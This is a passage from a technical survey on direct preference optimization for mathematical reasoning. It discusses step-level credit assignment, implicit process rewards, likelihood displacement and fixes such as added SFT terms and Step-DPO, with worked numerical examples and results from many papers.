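The example works because the data include all four solutions. Suppose instead that every pair compares the correct solution with the one that gets both steps wrong. A policy that picks the right option 73% of the time at the first step and 50% at the second fits these labels perfectly, and so does a policy with those percentages reversed. The data provide no basis for choosing between them. Gradient descent from the reference model ends up between the two and makes the right option more likely at both steps, even at the second step after a wrong start, where its true credit is zero. To locate the errors, DPO needs pairs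 in which a solution with a correct first step loses because of its second. In general, a step has to appear in both winning and losing solutions.

In real text, a line such as "two cans of 3 is 6" follows a different prefix nearly every time. The training updates from different preference pairs can average out only if the network treats these occurrences as the same step.

The theorem also assumes that the policy can set every probability separately. A policy that can't tell whether its first step was right has to use the same probabilities at step two either way. If we train it on equal numbers of pairs with each of the three failed solutions, the best it can do is pick the right option about 66% of the time at both steps. Every right option then gets a credit of +0.285 and every wrong one gets −0.400, so a right second step gets +0.285 even after a wrong first step, where it is worthless.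 In mathematics, noticing that an earlier line was wrong can be as hard as solving the problem, so this kind of credit error seems likely.

The Bradley-Terry model also requires noisy preferences. With a reward gap of 1, the better solution loses 27% of the time, and DPO estimates the size of the gap from this rate. An answer key never prefers the wrong answer, so the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows, and the optimal margin is infinite. In the two-step example, the credit of each right step would approach $\log 2 = 0.69$, and that of a wrong step on an otherwise sound path would fall towards minus infinity. Steps after a wrong start would have no definite credit. Training stops long before the credits reach these limits, so although their signs can still be right, their sizes depend on $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

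### How much more data do outcome labels need?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under one condition, outcome labels require only modestly more data than process labels. Without that condition, they might require far more, even if they contain enough information in principle.

Jia and colleagues analyse a learner that sees only the total reward of each solution and looks for step rewards that add up to these totals. The learner might overrate one step and underrate another, and still get the total right. They show that errors can cancel in this way only to a limited extent when many solutions pass through the same state. Various openings then lead to that state and various endings follow it. If the learner overrates some of the openings relative to the others, no single correction to the rewards for the endings can make all the totals right.

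With $n$ solutions of $H$ steps each, the error in judging a new policy is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the pair occurs under the new policy to how often it occurs in the data. Learning from process labels also requires data in proportion to $C$. Outcome labels therefore require no more data than process labels, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps.

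Coverage is a serious problem for language models because each state in the token-level process contains all the earlier text. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the reference model picks the right option half the time at each, and the new policy always picks it. If the state recorded only the step number, each right choice would be twice as common under the new policy as in the data, and $C$ would be 2. With all the earlier text in the state, $C$ is 1,024, because the fully correct text makes up one in 1,024 of the reference model's solutions and all of the new policy's. The bound then requires 512 times as many solutions as when $C$ is 2 for the same accuracy.

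Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they apply their result to DPO. For text, their coverage condition essentially reduces to coverage of complete responses, which older analyses already required. Process labels have the same $C$, so the theorem guarantees little for either kind of label and still gives no reason to think that outcome labels are much worse. The theorem describes the worst case, and a network that treats reworded solutions alike may need far less data.

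For preference labels, the bound has a further factor that includes $e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the range of possible total rewards. The term $e^{2V}$ is about 7 when the range is 1 and about 22,000 when it is 5. With a range of 5, the better solution wins up to 99.3% of the time. An answer key that is never wrong corresponds to an infinite range, so the bound gives no guarantee for the labels that researchers usually use in mathematics.

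### Colouring the tokens

Rafailov and colleagues looked for credit assignment in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. The writer of one post had been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers took a correct summary of the post, changed the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position, and coloured each token by its implicit reward. The false salary and job title stood out, while the other tokens kept similar values. In two further examples, the model assigned lower implicit rewards to the errors "busted knee" and "iPhone".

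The second error in the salary example stood out even though it came after the first. This is encouraging, because a method that can only detect that something has gone wrong would mark down everything from the first error onwards. But the researchers describe the evidence as qualitative and ask for larger studies. The errors also contradict the post directly, so the model only has to compare two pieces of text, whereas it has to calculate to see that 5 + 6 is not 13.

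Similar maps in other papers are less encouraging. In chat data, *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found nearly uniform token rewards after DPO, although the model did give lower rewards to several wrong tokens, including a "13". *Step-Controlled DPO* (2024) maps two faulty maths solutions, one that turns "4 less than a dozen" into 4 × (12 − 4) and another that adds up remainders it should not have added. The maps from plain DPO highlighted neither error, whereas those from a model trained with additional step-level supervision highlighted both.

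These are only two examples, both from the developers of a competing method. The choice of checkpoint also matters, since Zhao and colleagues found that the tokens with the largest implicit rewards keep changing for most of a training run.

*TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) maps the "risk" of individual tokens. Risk is high when a token from a rejected response has a positive implicit reward, meaning that the policy has come to favour it. In a GSM8K example, plain DPO leaves high-risk tokens scattered across the solution. In another arithmetic example, risk under the paper's method is highest on the incorrect numerals.

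These maps do not show which step is to blame. With perfect credit in the two-step example, the correct first step of a failed solution has an implicit reward of +0.263 and the faulty second step has −0.620, so the risk score would flag the correct step. If risk peaks on a wrong numeral, the policy has become more likely to write it than the reference model was, whereas credit assignment should make it less likely.

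Ji and Wan's method does raise accuracy. It adds a penalty on tokens whose risk is well above the median for the response, which pulls them back towards their reference probabilities. On GSM8K, accuracy averaged over three runs rose from 58.3% with DPO to 67.5%, a gap much too large to be chance. On a subset of GSM8K, their full method scored 80.7%, a version without token scores 75.1% and plain DPO 72.4%. The subset must have been fairly easy, since plain DPO did 14 points better on it than on the full test. A token-level correction can apparently improve on plain DPO, even though the risk scores don't identify faulty steps.

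### Step scores without step labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*. They wanted a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, without collecting labels for each step. They trained a model on whole responses with DPO or a similar loss, then computed its implicit reward for each step.

They justify this with a short identity. The probability of an opening is the sum of the probabilities of all its possible continuations. If $y_{\le t}$ is the solution up to step $t$, it follows that

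$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})} = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{\le t})}\Big[e^{\hat r_\theta(y)/\beta}\Big]$$

The left side is the implicit reward accumulated so far. The right side is a kind of average of the implicit rewards of complete solutions that the reference model could write from that point. Yuan and colleagues prove that this average lies between the ordinary mean and the maximum, approaching the mean for large $\beta$ and the maximum for small $\beta$. A step's score is the change in the accumulated implicit reward over that step.

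With their $\beta$ of 0.05, the ideal credits in the two-step example would be +0.035 for each right step and about −0.93 and −0.97 for the wrong ones. The credits then consist almost entirely of penalties for errors, because the average is close to the best outcome still possible.

The identity holds for any two language models, trained or not. It guarantees that a model's step scores are consistent with its own scores for complete solutions. If the scores for complete solutions are wrong, the step scores will be wrong too, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

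Yuan and colleagues took about 33,000 mathematics problems and sampled eight solutions to each from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They checked the answers, paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, and trained the same model on the pairs with DPO. To test the resulting scorer, they used three language models to generate 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem in MATH-500. They rated each solution by the lowest score any of its steps received, then selected the highest-rated one.

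The chosen solutions averaged 50.4% accuracy. Yuan and colleagues' own version of Math-Shepherd, a method that uses step labels, reached 47.8% with the same training problems and solutions. Math-Shepherd labels a step by having a model finish the solution several times from that point and checking the answers, so a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step needs 80 extra samples. Building the scorer with Math-Shepherd took about 38.8 times as much computation as with the version of the implicit method that needed the least, which scored 48.4%. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no gain, though the researchers warn that these labels are noisy.

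The 2.6-point lead over Math-Shepherd is only suggestive, because each accuracy on 500 problems has a standard error of up to 2.2 points. The method's low resource use is the clearer result. But picking a good solution from a list is a test of outcomes, and a scorer can do well on it without locating any errors. Before any of this training, picking solutions by the Llama model's own probabilities already gave an average accuracy of 45.8%, while a random solution from each of the three models would have been right about 39% of the time.

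The Llama scorer also got worse at solving problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 45.2% to 25.8% after the DPO training. If its implicit rewards had been correct for all the text it might write, its accuracy should have risen, because the optimal policy makes steps with a positive advantage more likely. The scorer evidently ranked other models' solutions well while shifting probability towards bad solutions of its own.

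A model can rank answers accurately without being able to produce a correct one. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained an implicit reward model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point of a network once. It ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly but couldn't produce a single correct cycle.

### Finding the first error

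*ProcessBench* (2024) directly tests whether models can locate errors. Each item is a problem with a step-by-step solution, and the task is to name the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Steps after the first error don't count, because their correctness is debatable, as with the last line of Beth's faulty solution. The score is F1, here the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on error-free ones.

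*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports ProcessBench results for two EurusPRM models, which use Yuan and colleagues' implicit method, and for several models trained on step labels. The last column below covers only solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step.

| Model (7 billion parameters) | Training labels | Average F1 | Errors found when the answer is right |
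|---|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | Whole responses | 31.2 | 23.5% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Whole responses | 31.3 | 27.4% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Steps, from sampled continuations | 31.5 | 13.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Steps, from human readers | 56.5 | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Steps, from continuations checked by a language model | 73.5 | 53.9% |

The implicit models do far worse than the ones trained on careful step labels. They do about as well as Math-Shepherd, which was trained on automatic step labels, so those labels are no better than outcome labels here. The comparison is rough because the models were also trained on different problems.

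Most of the shortfall on the easiest problems comes from false alarms. On GSM8K, EurusPRM-Stage2 located the first error in 51.2% of the faulty solutions, close to the 53.1% for the model trained on human labels. But EurusPRM-Stage2 accepted only 44.0% of the error-free solutions, while the model trained on human labels accepted 95.3%. Calibration may explain part of this gap, because an implicit reward has no obvious threshold below which a step counts as wrong. On the olympiad-level problems, the implicit models also missed more errors.

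Solutions with a wrong step but a right answer are the hardest case for outcome labels, which mark them as good. The EurusPRM models still beat Math-Shepherd on these solutions, so they must have learned something about steps from other solutions. The table's averages give seven GSM8K solutions the same weight as 259 from a much harder set. If every solution counts equally, both EurusPRM models find about 21% of the errors.

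The same paper helps explain why success at picking solutions doesn't carry over to finding errors. For both EurusPRM models, the final step, which usually contains the answer, had the lowest score in more than 40% of the solutions examined. Scoring a solution by its lowest step then largely means scoring its answer, as an ordinary outcome model does. EurusPRM also did poorly at picking solutions in these tests. Choosing among eight solutions per problem on seven benchmarks, the two versions averaged 61.6% and 62.0%, compared with 66.2% for a simple majority vote.

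### The same step in other words

One possible reason for these weak results is that implicit rewards depend heavily on exact wording. Razin and colleagues compared them with explicit reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the text, and trained both kinds on the same data with the same loss. In one experiment, the chosen responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed, with only four versions of each. Both kinds of model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones got only about 2% right.

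Guessing would give 50%, so training had pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction. Razin and colleagues trace this to the softmax. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of others that could replace it, which are often synonyms. An explicit model isn't affected by this, because similar meanings tend to have similar internal representations.

This matters for credit assignment because the credit a step earns in one solution must carry over when the step appears in another. If training rewards "two cans of 3 is 6" in one pair, the reworded line "each can has 3, which makes 6" may gain no credit or even lose some. The four fixed responses are an extreme case, however. With larger and more varied training sets, implicit models still did worse than explicit ones on reworded or translated answers, but they did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from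 chat to mathematics or code. Razin and colleagues tested only complete responses, so applying their results to single steps is an inference.

### Combining the two kinds of label

Outcome labels can be more useful when the model can already roughly estimate where errors are likely. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a separate process reward model on both step labels and outcome labels. For each step, it estimates the probability that the step breaks a sound solution and the probability that it repairs a broken one. These estimates are combined into a probability that the solution is sound at the end, which training then corrects using the outcome label.

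Suppose a model estimates that the first step of a two-step solution had a 10% chance of introducing an error and the second a 60% chance, with no chance of repair. If the solution is labelled wrong, training raises both estimates, but the gradient on the second step's logit is six times as large as the gradient on the first's, whereas DPO gives both steps the same coefficient.

The model's initial estimate of which step is wrong comes from process labels. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K, a large set of human judgements on single steps, and added three outcome-labelled solutions for each step-labelled one. They chose outcome data that a language model had filtered to reduce the number of right answers with bad reasoning. Their model beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by an average of 5.6% when it guided a step-by-step search for solutions and by 2.1% when it supplied rewards for reinforcement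 learning. They treat outcome labels as a cheap complement to process labels, which they still consider particularly valuable for judging individual steps.

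## Why does whole-response DPO sometimes raise and sometimes lower accuracy on mathematics?

Yuan and colleagues' Llama model lost more than 40% of its accuracy on MATH-500 after DPO training, but in other experiments DPO on the same kind of pairs has raised accuracy. Failed credit assignment could explain the losses. A simpler possible explanation is that training sometimes makes correct solutions less likely as a whole, whichever of their steps get the credit.

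### How the loss can improve while the correct solution becomes rarer

Suppose both solutions in a pair start with a log-probability of −20, and training lowers the chosen one to −25 and the rejected one to −40. The gap between them has grown by 15, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin rises from 0 to 1.5 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20. Yet the correct solution is now about 148 times ($e^5$) less likely than before training.

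In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses even as training reduces the loss. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so if both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses must gain it.

For a given reference model, the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) plots the loss for a pair whose chosen and rejected responses have reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. Raising the chosen probability from 0.4 to 1 would add only 0.92 to the gap. Cutting the rejected probability from 0.1 to 0.001 adds 4.6, and further cuts can add any amount. The loss therefore approaches its minimum as the rejected probability approaches zero, even if the chosen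 probability stays the same or drops somewhat.

Displacement and credit assignment are separate problems, and credit assignment can fail without displacement. In the two-step example, training on pairs that compare two right steps with two wrong ones makes the correct solution more likely, but the pairs don't identify which step mattered.

Displacement can also occur when there are no steps at all. Razin and colleagues trained models with DPO on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and both responses were one token long. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, while variants such as "yes" gained. That shift is harmless. But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. (These are averages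 over ten runs, at the lowest point in each.)

### Why an upward push can end in a fall

The cross-effects that can erode a single chosen token can also lower a whole chosen response. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two responses' total log-probabilities. After one small step of plain gradient descent on a single pair, those log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta_w \approx \eta\beta\sigma(-m)\big[\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big], \qquad \Delta_l \approx \eta\beta\sigma(-m)\big[g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big]$$

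The chosen response loses probability if $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so this happens only if the gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is longer. Suppose the lengths are 2 for the chosen response and 5 for the rejected one, and the dot product is 6. The chosen response then changes by 4 − 6 = −2 units and the rejected one by 6 − 25 = −19. Both responses lose probability, but the gap still grows by 17 units. If the dot product were 3, the chosen response would instead rise by 4 − 3 = 1 unit.

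In 2024, Arka Pal and colleagues attributed displacement to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that a few changes turn one response into the other. According to Razin and colleagues, Pal's team showed in controlled settings that such pairs can cause it. This would be a particular problem in mathematics, where one character can decide whether a solution is right. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) gives the example of changing 2 + 2 = 4 to 2 + 2 = 5.

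Pal's team proposed DPO-Positive, which penalises the policy whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \lambda\max(0,\,-\hat r_w)\big)$$

In the example with log-probabilities of −25 and −40, the chosen response has an implicit reward of −0.5. With $\lambda = 5$, the penalty is 2.5 and the loss is 1.31, well above its starting value of 0.69. Cho and colleagues object that this loss, too, approaches its minimum as the rejected response's probability goes to zero. If the rejected response's log-probability fell below −50, the loss would be lower than at the start despite the penalty.

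Razin and colleagues offer a different account of which pairs cause trouble. It uses hidden representations, the vectors that a network computes from the text so far and then converts into probabilities for the next token. They simplify the network by treating these vectors as parameters that training can change freely. Under this assumption, they prove that the chosen response tends to fall further when its hidden representations are more closely aligned with those of the rejected response. Their theorem weights each pair of vectors separately. The weights were mostly positive in the models they checked, so they set them all to 1 and obtained a simple score:

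$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden representations over the chosen and the rejected response. The score has the same form as the gradient condition above, and a higher score predicts a larger fall.

Razin and colleagues tested this by ranking the pairs in two chat datasets by this score and running DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. In the first dataset, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell further in every group with a higher score, and it rose in the low-scoring groups. The second dataset gave similar results. When they ranked the pairs by edit distance instead, the chosen log-probability rose in almost every group, so edit distance is a poor predictor of these falls in ordinary chat data. Pal's result may still hold for arithmetic pairs that differ in one digit, since Razin and colleagues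 did not test mathematics.

Findings also differ on whether training on a single pair is enough to lower the probability of the chosen response. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025), one gradient step on one pair raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one, as intended. A step on many pairs together lowered the probability of many of the chosen responses, which Kim and colleagues attribute partly to similarities in meaning between responses. The single-pair results are compatible, because Kim's team took one step and Razin's team followed a whole training run. Data for mathematics often include several pairs for the same problem, so training on one pair can easily affect the responses in another.

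### From rarer solutions to wrong answers

Razin and colleagues argue that displacement does the most damage where only a few responses are correct, and they regard earlier reports of DPO harming mathematical performance as cases of this. Suppose displacement moves 20 percentage points of probability away from the chosen response and similar ones. In chat, perhaps 80% of that would go to other acceptable replies, so the share of acceptable replies would fall by 4 points. In mathematics, if only 10% of it went to correct solutions, accuracy would fall by 18 points.

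A problem with one correct answer can have many correct solutions. A solution with a log-probability of −20 accounts for about two billionths of the policy's output, so making it less likely has no noticeable effect on accuracy. For example, accuracy doesn't suffer if the model merely writes "Roger had 5 balls" instead of "Roger started with 5 balls". DPO does harm accuracy if it also makes other correct solutions less likely, including ones that aren't in the data.

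### Keeping the correct solutions likely

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran the most informative experiment on this question in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They used the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 to sample 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems, and added the human-written solution so that every problem had at least one correct one. They then sorted the solutions into right and wrong with an answer key and formed ten pairs per problem, each with one right and one wrong solution. After filtering, 55,000 to 60,000 pairs remained.

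They then added the SFT loss on the chosen solution to the DPO loss, divided by the solution's length:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The trained model generated the pairs for the next round and served as that round's reference model. The table gives accuracy in per cent. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
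|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 2 chat) | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| DPO with the SFT term, one round | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| DPO with the SFT term, final round | 81.6 | 20.8 | 86.7 |

On GSM8K, the added term raised accuracy by 11.3 points with the same pairs, far more than chance could explain. It has to act during preference training, because SFT followed by DPO gave only 60.3%. The term contains no information about which step of the rejected solution was wrong, so most of plain DPO's shortfall here could be fixed without locating errors. This weakens the argument that poor results from DPO in mathematics show a failure of credit assignment.

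The rejected solutions also helped on GSM8K. SFT on the chosen solutions alone scored 7.9 points lower than one round of the combined loss, and it raised the log-probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones. But on MATH, the combined loss beat SFT by only 0.9 points after one round. The standard error of that gap is about 0.75, so the rejected solutions may have added nothing in the first round. A second round with newly sampled pairs helped more than doubling the number of pairs in the first round, reaching 78.0% on GSM8K compared with 74.8%.

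Pang and colleagues also found that on GSM8K, plain DPO made the chosen solutions less likely, especially after SFT on those same solutions, while DPO with the added term made them more likely. SFT might worsen the fall because confident tokens have small gradients, which makes it easier for $g_w\cdot g_l$ to exceed $\|g_w\|^2$. But displacement doesn't explain all the results, and the chosen log-probability alone is a poor guide to accuracy. Plain DPO raised GSM8K accuracy by 6.2 points even as the chosen solutions became less likely. On both MATH and ARC-Challenge, the chosen log-probability barely rose, but accuracy stayed flat on MATH and rose by 5 points on ARC-Challenge.

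Cho and colleagues criticise the added SFT term as sensitive to its weight. With the common settings $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, they calculate that it outweighs DPO's push on the chosen response at least tenfold, which could pull the policy far from the reference model. Their formula, however, leaves out the division by length that Pang and colleagues use. With that division, the SFT term gives each token of a 200-token solution an extra push of 1/200 = 0.005, compared with 0.05 from DPO at the start. DPO's push fades as the margin grows, and the two become equal at a margin of about 2.9. The SFT term dominates after that, so it acts mainly as a late correction.

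### GSM8K scores after training on chat data

Some of the largest reported falls in accuracy come from training on preferences between general assistant replies. Meng, Xia and Chen trained four models on such preferences, using nine preference losses, and then tested them on GSM8K. The "Base" models had already been through SFT on chat data. Four of the nine losses, including the odds-ratio loss ORPO, contain an SFT term on the chosen response.

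| Starting model | Before | DPO | Five losses without an SFT term (range) | Four losses with an SFT term (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct, 8B | 68.7 | 49.8 | 43.9–58.2 | 64.6–67.4 |
| Llama-3-Base, 8B | 46.3 | 38.7 | 22.7–39.3 | 44.3–50.0 |
| Mistral-Instruct, 7B | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3–40.3 | 36.9–39.7 |
| Mistral-Base, 7B | 28.1 | 21.8 | 18.1–38.5 | 4.8–42.2 |

SimPO itself scored 50.7% with Llama-3-Instruct, a fall of 18 points. Meng, Xia and Chen remark that ORPO preserved accuracy better than the others and suggest that its SFT term is the reason. ORPO still fell by about 4 points in both Instruct settings, but the wider results partly support their explanation. For both Llama models, every loss with an SFT term did better than every loss without one. The Mistral models don't show this split, and one loss with an SFT term reduced Mistral-Base's score to 4.8%.

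These results provide very little evidence about credit assignment, because the training pairs compared chat replies, which generally contained no faulty line of arithmetic. GSM8K was used to test for side effects of this training, and Meng, Xia and Chen also mention the choice of training data, the hyperparameters and a mismatch in prompt format as possible causes of the falls in accuracy. MMLU scores hardly changed, with Llama-3-Instruct going from 67.1% to 66.9% under DPO. The difference between these falls on GSM8K and the gains Pang and colleagues found therefore partly reflects the difference between training on pairs of chat replies and training on pairs of mathematical solutions.

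### Fixes from 2025 and 2026

An SFT term counteracts displacement by adding a separate term to the DPO loss. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the DPO loss, multiplying the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1. In the example with gradient lengths of 2 and 5, setting $f = 0.5$ changes the chosen bracket from −2 to 4 − 3 = +1, so the chosen response now gains probability. The rejected bracket changes from −19 to −6.5, and the gap grows by 7.5 units instead of 17.

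Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds whenever the two gradients have a positive dot product and the rejected response's gradient has a large enough norm. The dot product was positive for 71.4% of the pairs in their chat test set, so for the rest DPO-Shift would make the chosen response less likely than DPO does. They recommend keeping $f$ close to 1.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the KL penalty. They show that a weaker penalty, covering only the responses in the training data, leads to exactly the same loss. If some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as that of every response in it, the optimum under this weaker penalty gives each response in the data at most 37% of its reference probability.

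The 37% is $1/e$. The KL divergence averages $t\log t$, where $t$ is the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. This function is lowest at $t = 1/e$. Pipano and colleagues replace it with $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$, so the bound no longer forces a fall. The new function isn't convex, but they prove that the derivation still works. In the resulting loss, SquaredPO, the implicit reward is $\beta\log(t)/t$. If a chosen response drops to half its reference probability, its effective $\beta$ doubles, and a further fall is penalised more heavily.

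Another option is to filter the training data. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, plain DPO instead cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding an SFT term prevented the drop, but training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did. Their experiments, like those on DPO-Shift and SquaredPO, used chat, summarisation or safety data, so it is unknown whether any of these fixes would match the SFT term in mathematics.

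### Long reasoning traces

Recent reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer. In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used preference training to shorten these reasoning traces in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The chosen trace in each pair was short and correct, and the rejected one was longer and could be right or wrong. They followed 1,000 pairs during training. Both traces became less likely in 75.4% of the pairs, and both became more likely in 21.2%. The chosen trace became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, in only 3.4%.

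They then compared DPO with and without an SFT term on identical data, which they had built by an earlier method for shortening traces.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Tokens per correct MATH-500 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 92.4% | 3,709 |
| DPO | 51.3% | 90.4% | 2,777 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 55.8% | 92.8% | 2,373 |

The pattern resembles Pang and colleagues' result, but the evidence is weaker. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 4.6-point gap between the two losses is less than one and a half problems, although Pan and colleagues averaged 16 runs. The pairs also trained the model to be brief as much as to be correct. When both traces in a pair are right, there may be no faulty step, in which case failing to find one can't explain why accuracy fell under plain DPO.

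Pan and colleagues attribute the joint falls partly to small edit distances between chosen and rejected responses. That is hard to reconcile with their data, in which a correct trace counted as rejected only if it was at least 1.5 times as long as the chosen one. Razin and colleagues' account seems to fit better. They found that pairs with a longer rejected response tend to have higher CHES scores, because nearly all hidden representations in current models have positive dot products with one another.

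Some open reasoning models are still trained partly with DPO. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training Olmo 3 Think in three stages: SFT on long reasoning traces, DPO on "high-contrast paired data", and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores the model's new attempts by automatic checks such as comparison with a known answer. High-contrast pairs are a sensible choice if similar responses cause displacement. The finished model's scores reflect all three stages, so we can't tell from them how much DPO contributed. The last stage also has a safeguard that DPO lacks, because the average reward falls if correct solutions become rarer among the model's own attempts. The DPO loss on a fixed set of pairs can keep improving even when this happens.

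## What changes when the pair differs in a single step or branch?

With ordinary preference pairs, the policy can learn which step in a pair mattered only from many other pairs. A more direct approach is to find the faulty step before training and build the pair around it. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method of this kind. Both sides of each pair start from the same correct steps, and the loss compares only the next step.

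### How Step-DPO builds a pair

Lai and colleagues have the model solve problems with known answers, ending the prompt with "Step 1:" so that the model numbers its steps. They keep the solutions that reach a wrong answer, and GPT-4 or a person finds the first wrong step in each. This step, step $k$, becomes the rejected step $s_l$. The model then continues several times from the $k-1$ correct steps before it. The researchers keep the continuations that reach the right answer and use the first step of one of them as the chosen step $s_w$.

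In the tennis-ball problem, the shared part would be the two lines stating that Roger started with 5 balls and that two cans hold 6. The rejected step would be 5 + 6 = 13 and the chosen step 5 + 6 = 11. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w\mid x,s_{<k})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l\mid x,s_{<k})}\right)$$

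where $s_{<k}$ stands for the shared steps. This is the DPO loss with a longer prompt and shorter responses. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, therefore describe Step-DPO as "more of a data construction method" than a new loss.

Like Step-DPO, ordinary DPO gives no training signal to tokens in an opening that both responses share. Step-DPO also leaves out everything after the error, so the answer line that only copies the 13 no longer gets half of the signal.

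Lai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.4 or 0.5. At 0.4, the margin reaches 2 once the chosen step has gained 5 units of log-probability relative to the rejected one, compared with 20 units at $\beta = 0.1$. The updates therefore weaken after a much smaller change.

Pairs that differ in a single step can still show likelihood displacement, as Razin and colleagues' one-token pairs did, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two steps.

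The chosen steps come from the model itself because a step from another source may be very improbable under the reference model and hard to learn. When Lai and colleagues used GPT-4's corrections instead, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model scored 55.1% on MATH, compared with 55.8% when it was trained on its own steps. That difference is too small to establish whether the model's own steps work better.

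### The test with 5,000 pairs

To compare Step-DPO directly with DPO, Lai and colleagues trained two Qwen2 models on 5,000 pairs. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.8% after SFT, 55.0% with DPO and 55.8% with Step-DPO. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 61.7% after SFT, 62.5% with DPO and 64.1% with Step-DPO.

Step-DPO scores higher than DPO on MATH by 0.8 points for the smaller model and 1.6 points for the larger one. With 5,000 test problems, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 1.0 points, so the smaller model's improvement is less than one standard error.

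This probably overstates the uncertainty, since both versions start from the same model and answer the same questions. If exactly one of them is correct on a fraction $d$ of the $n$ problems, the standard error of the gap is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. If that happens on one problem in ten, the standard error is 0.45 points, and the choice of test problems would be unlikely to explain the larger model's lead. Lai and colleagues don't report the disagreement rate or the variation between training runs.

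The evidence is stronger that Step-DPO is better than no preference training. Lai and colleagues trained eight models on the full set of 10,000 pairs, and all eight improved on MATH, by 1.0 to 3.0 points. Gains on GSM8K ranged from zero to 1.6 points.

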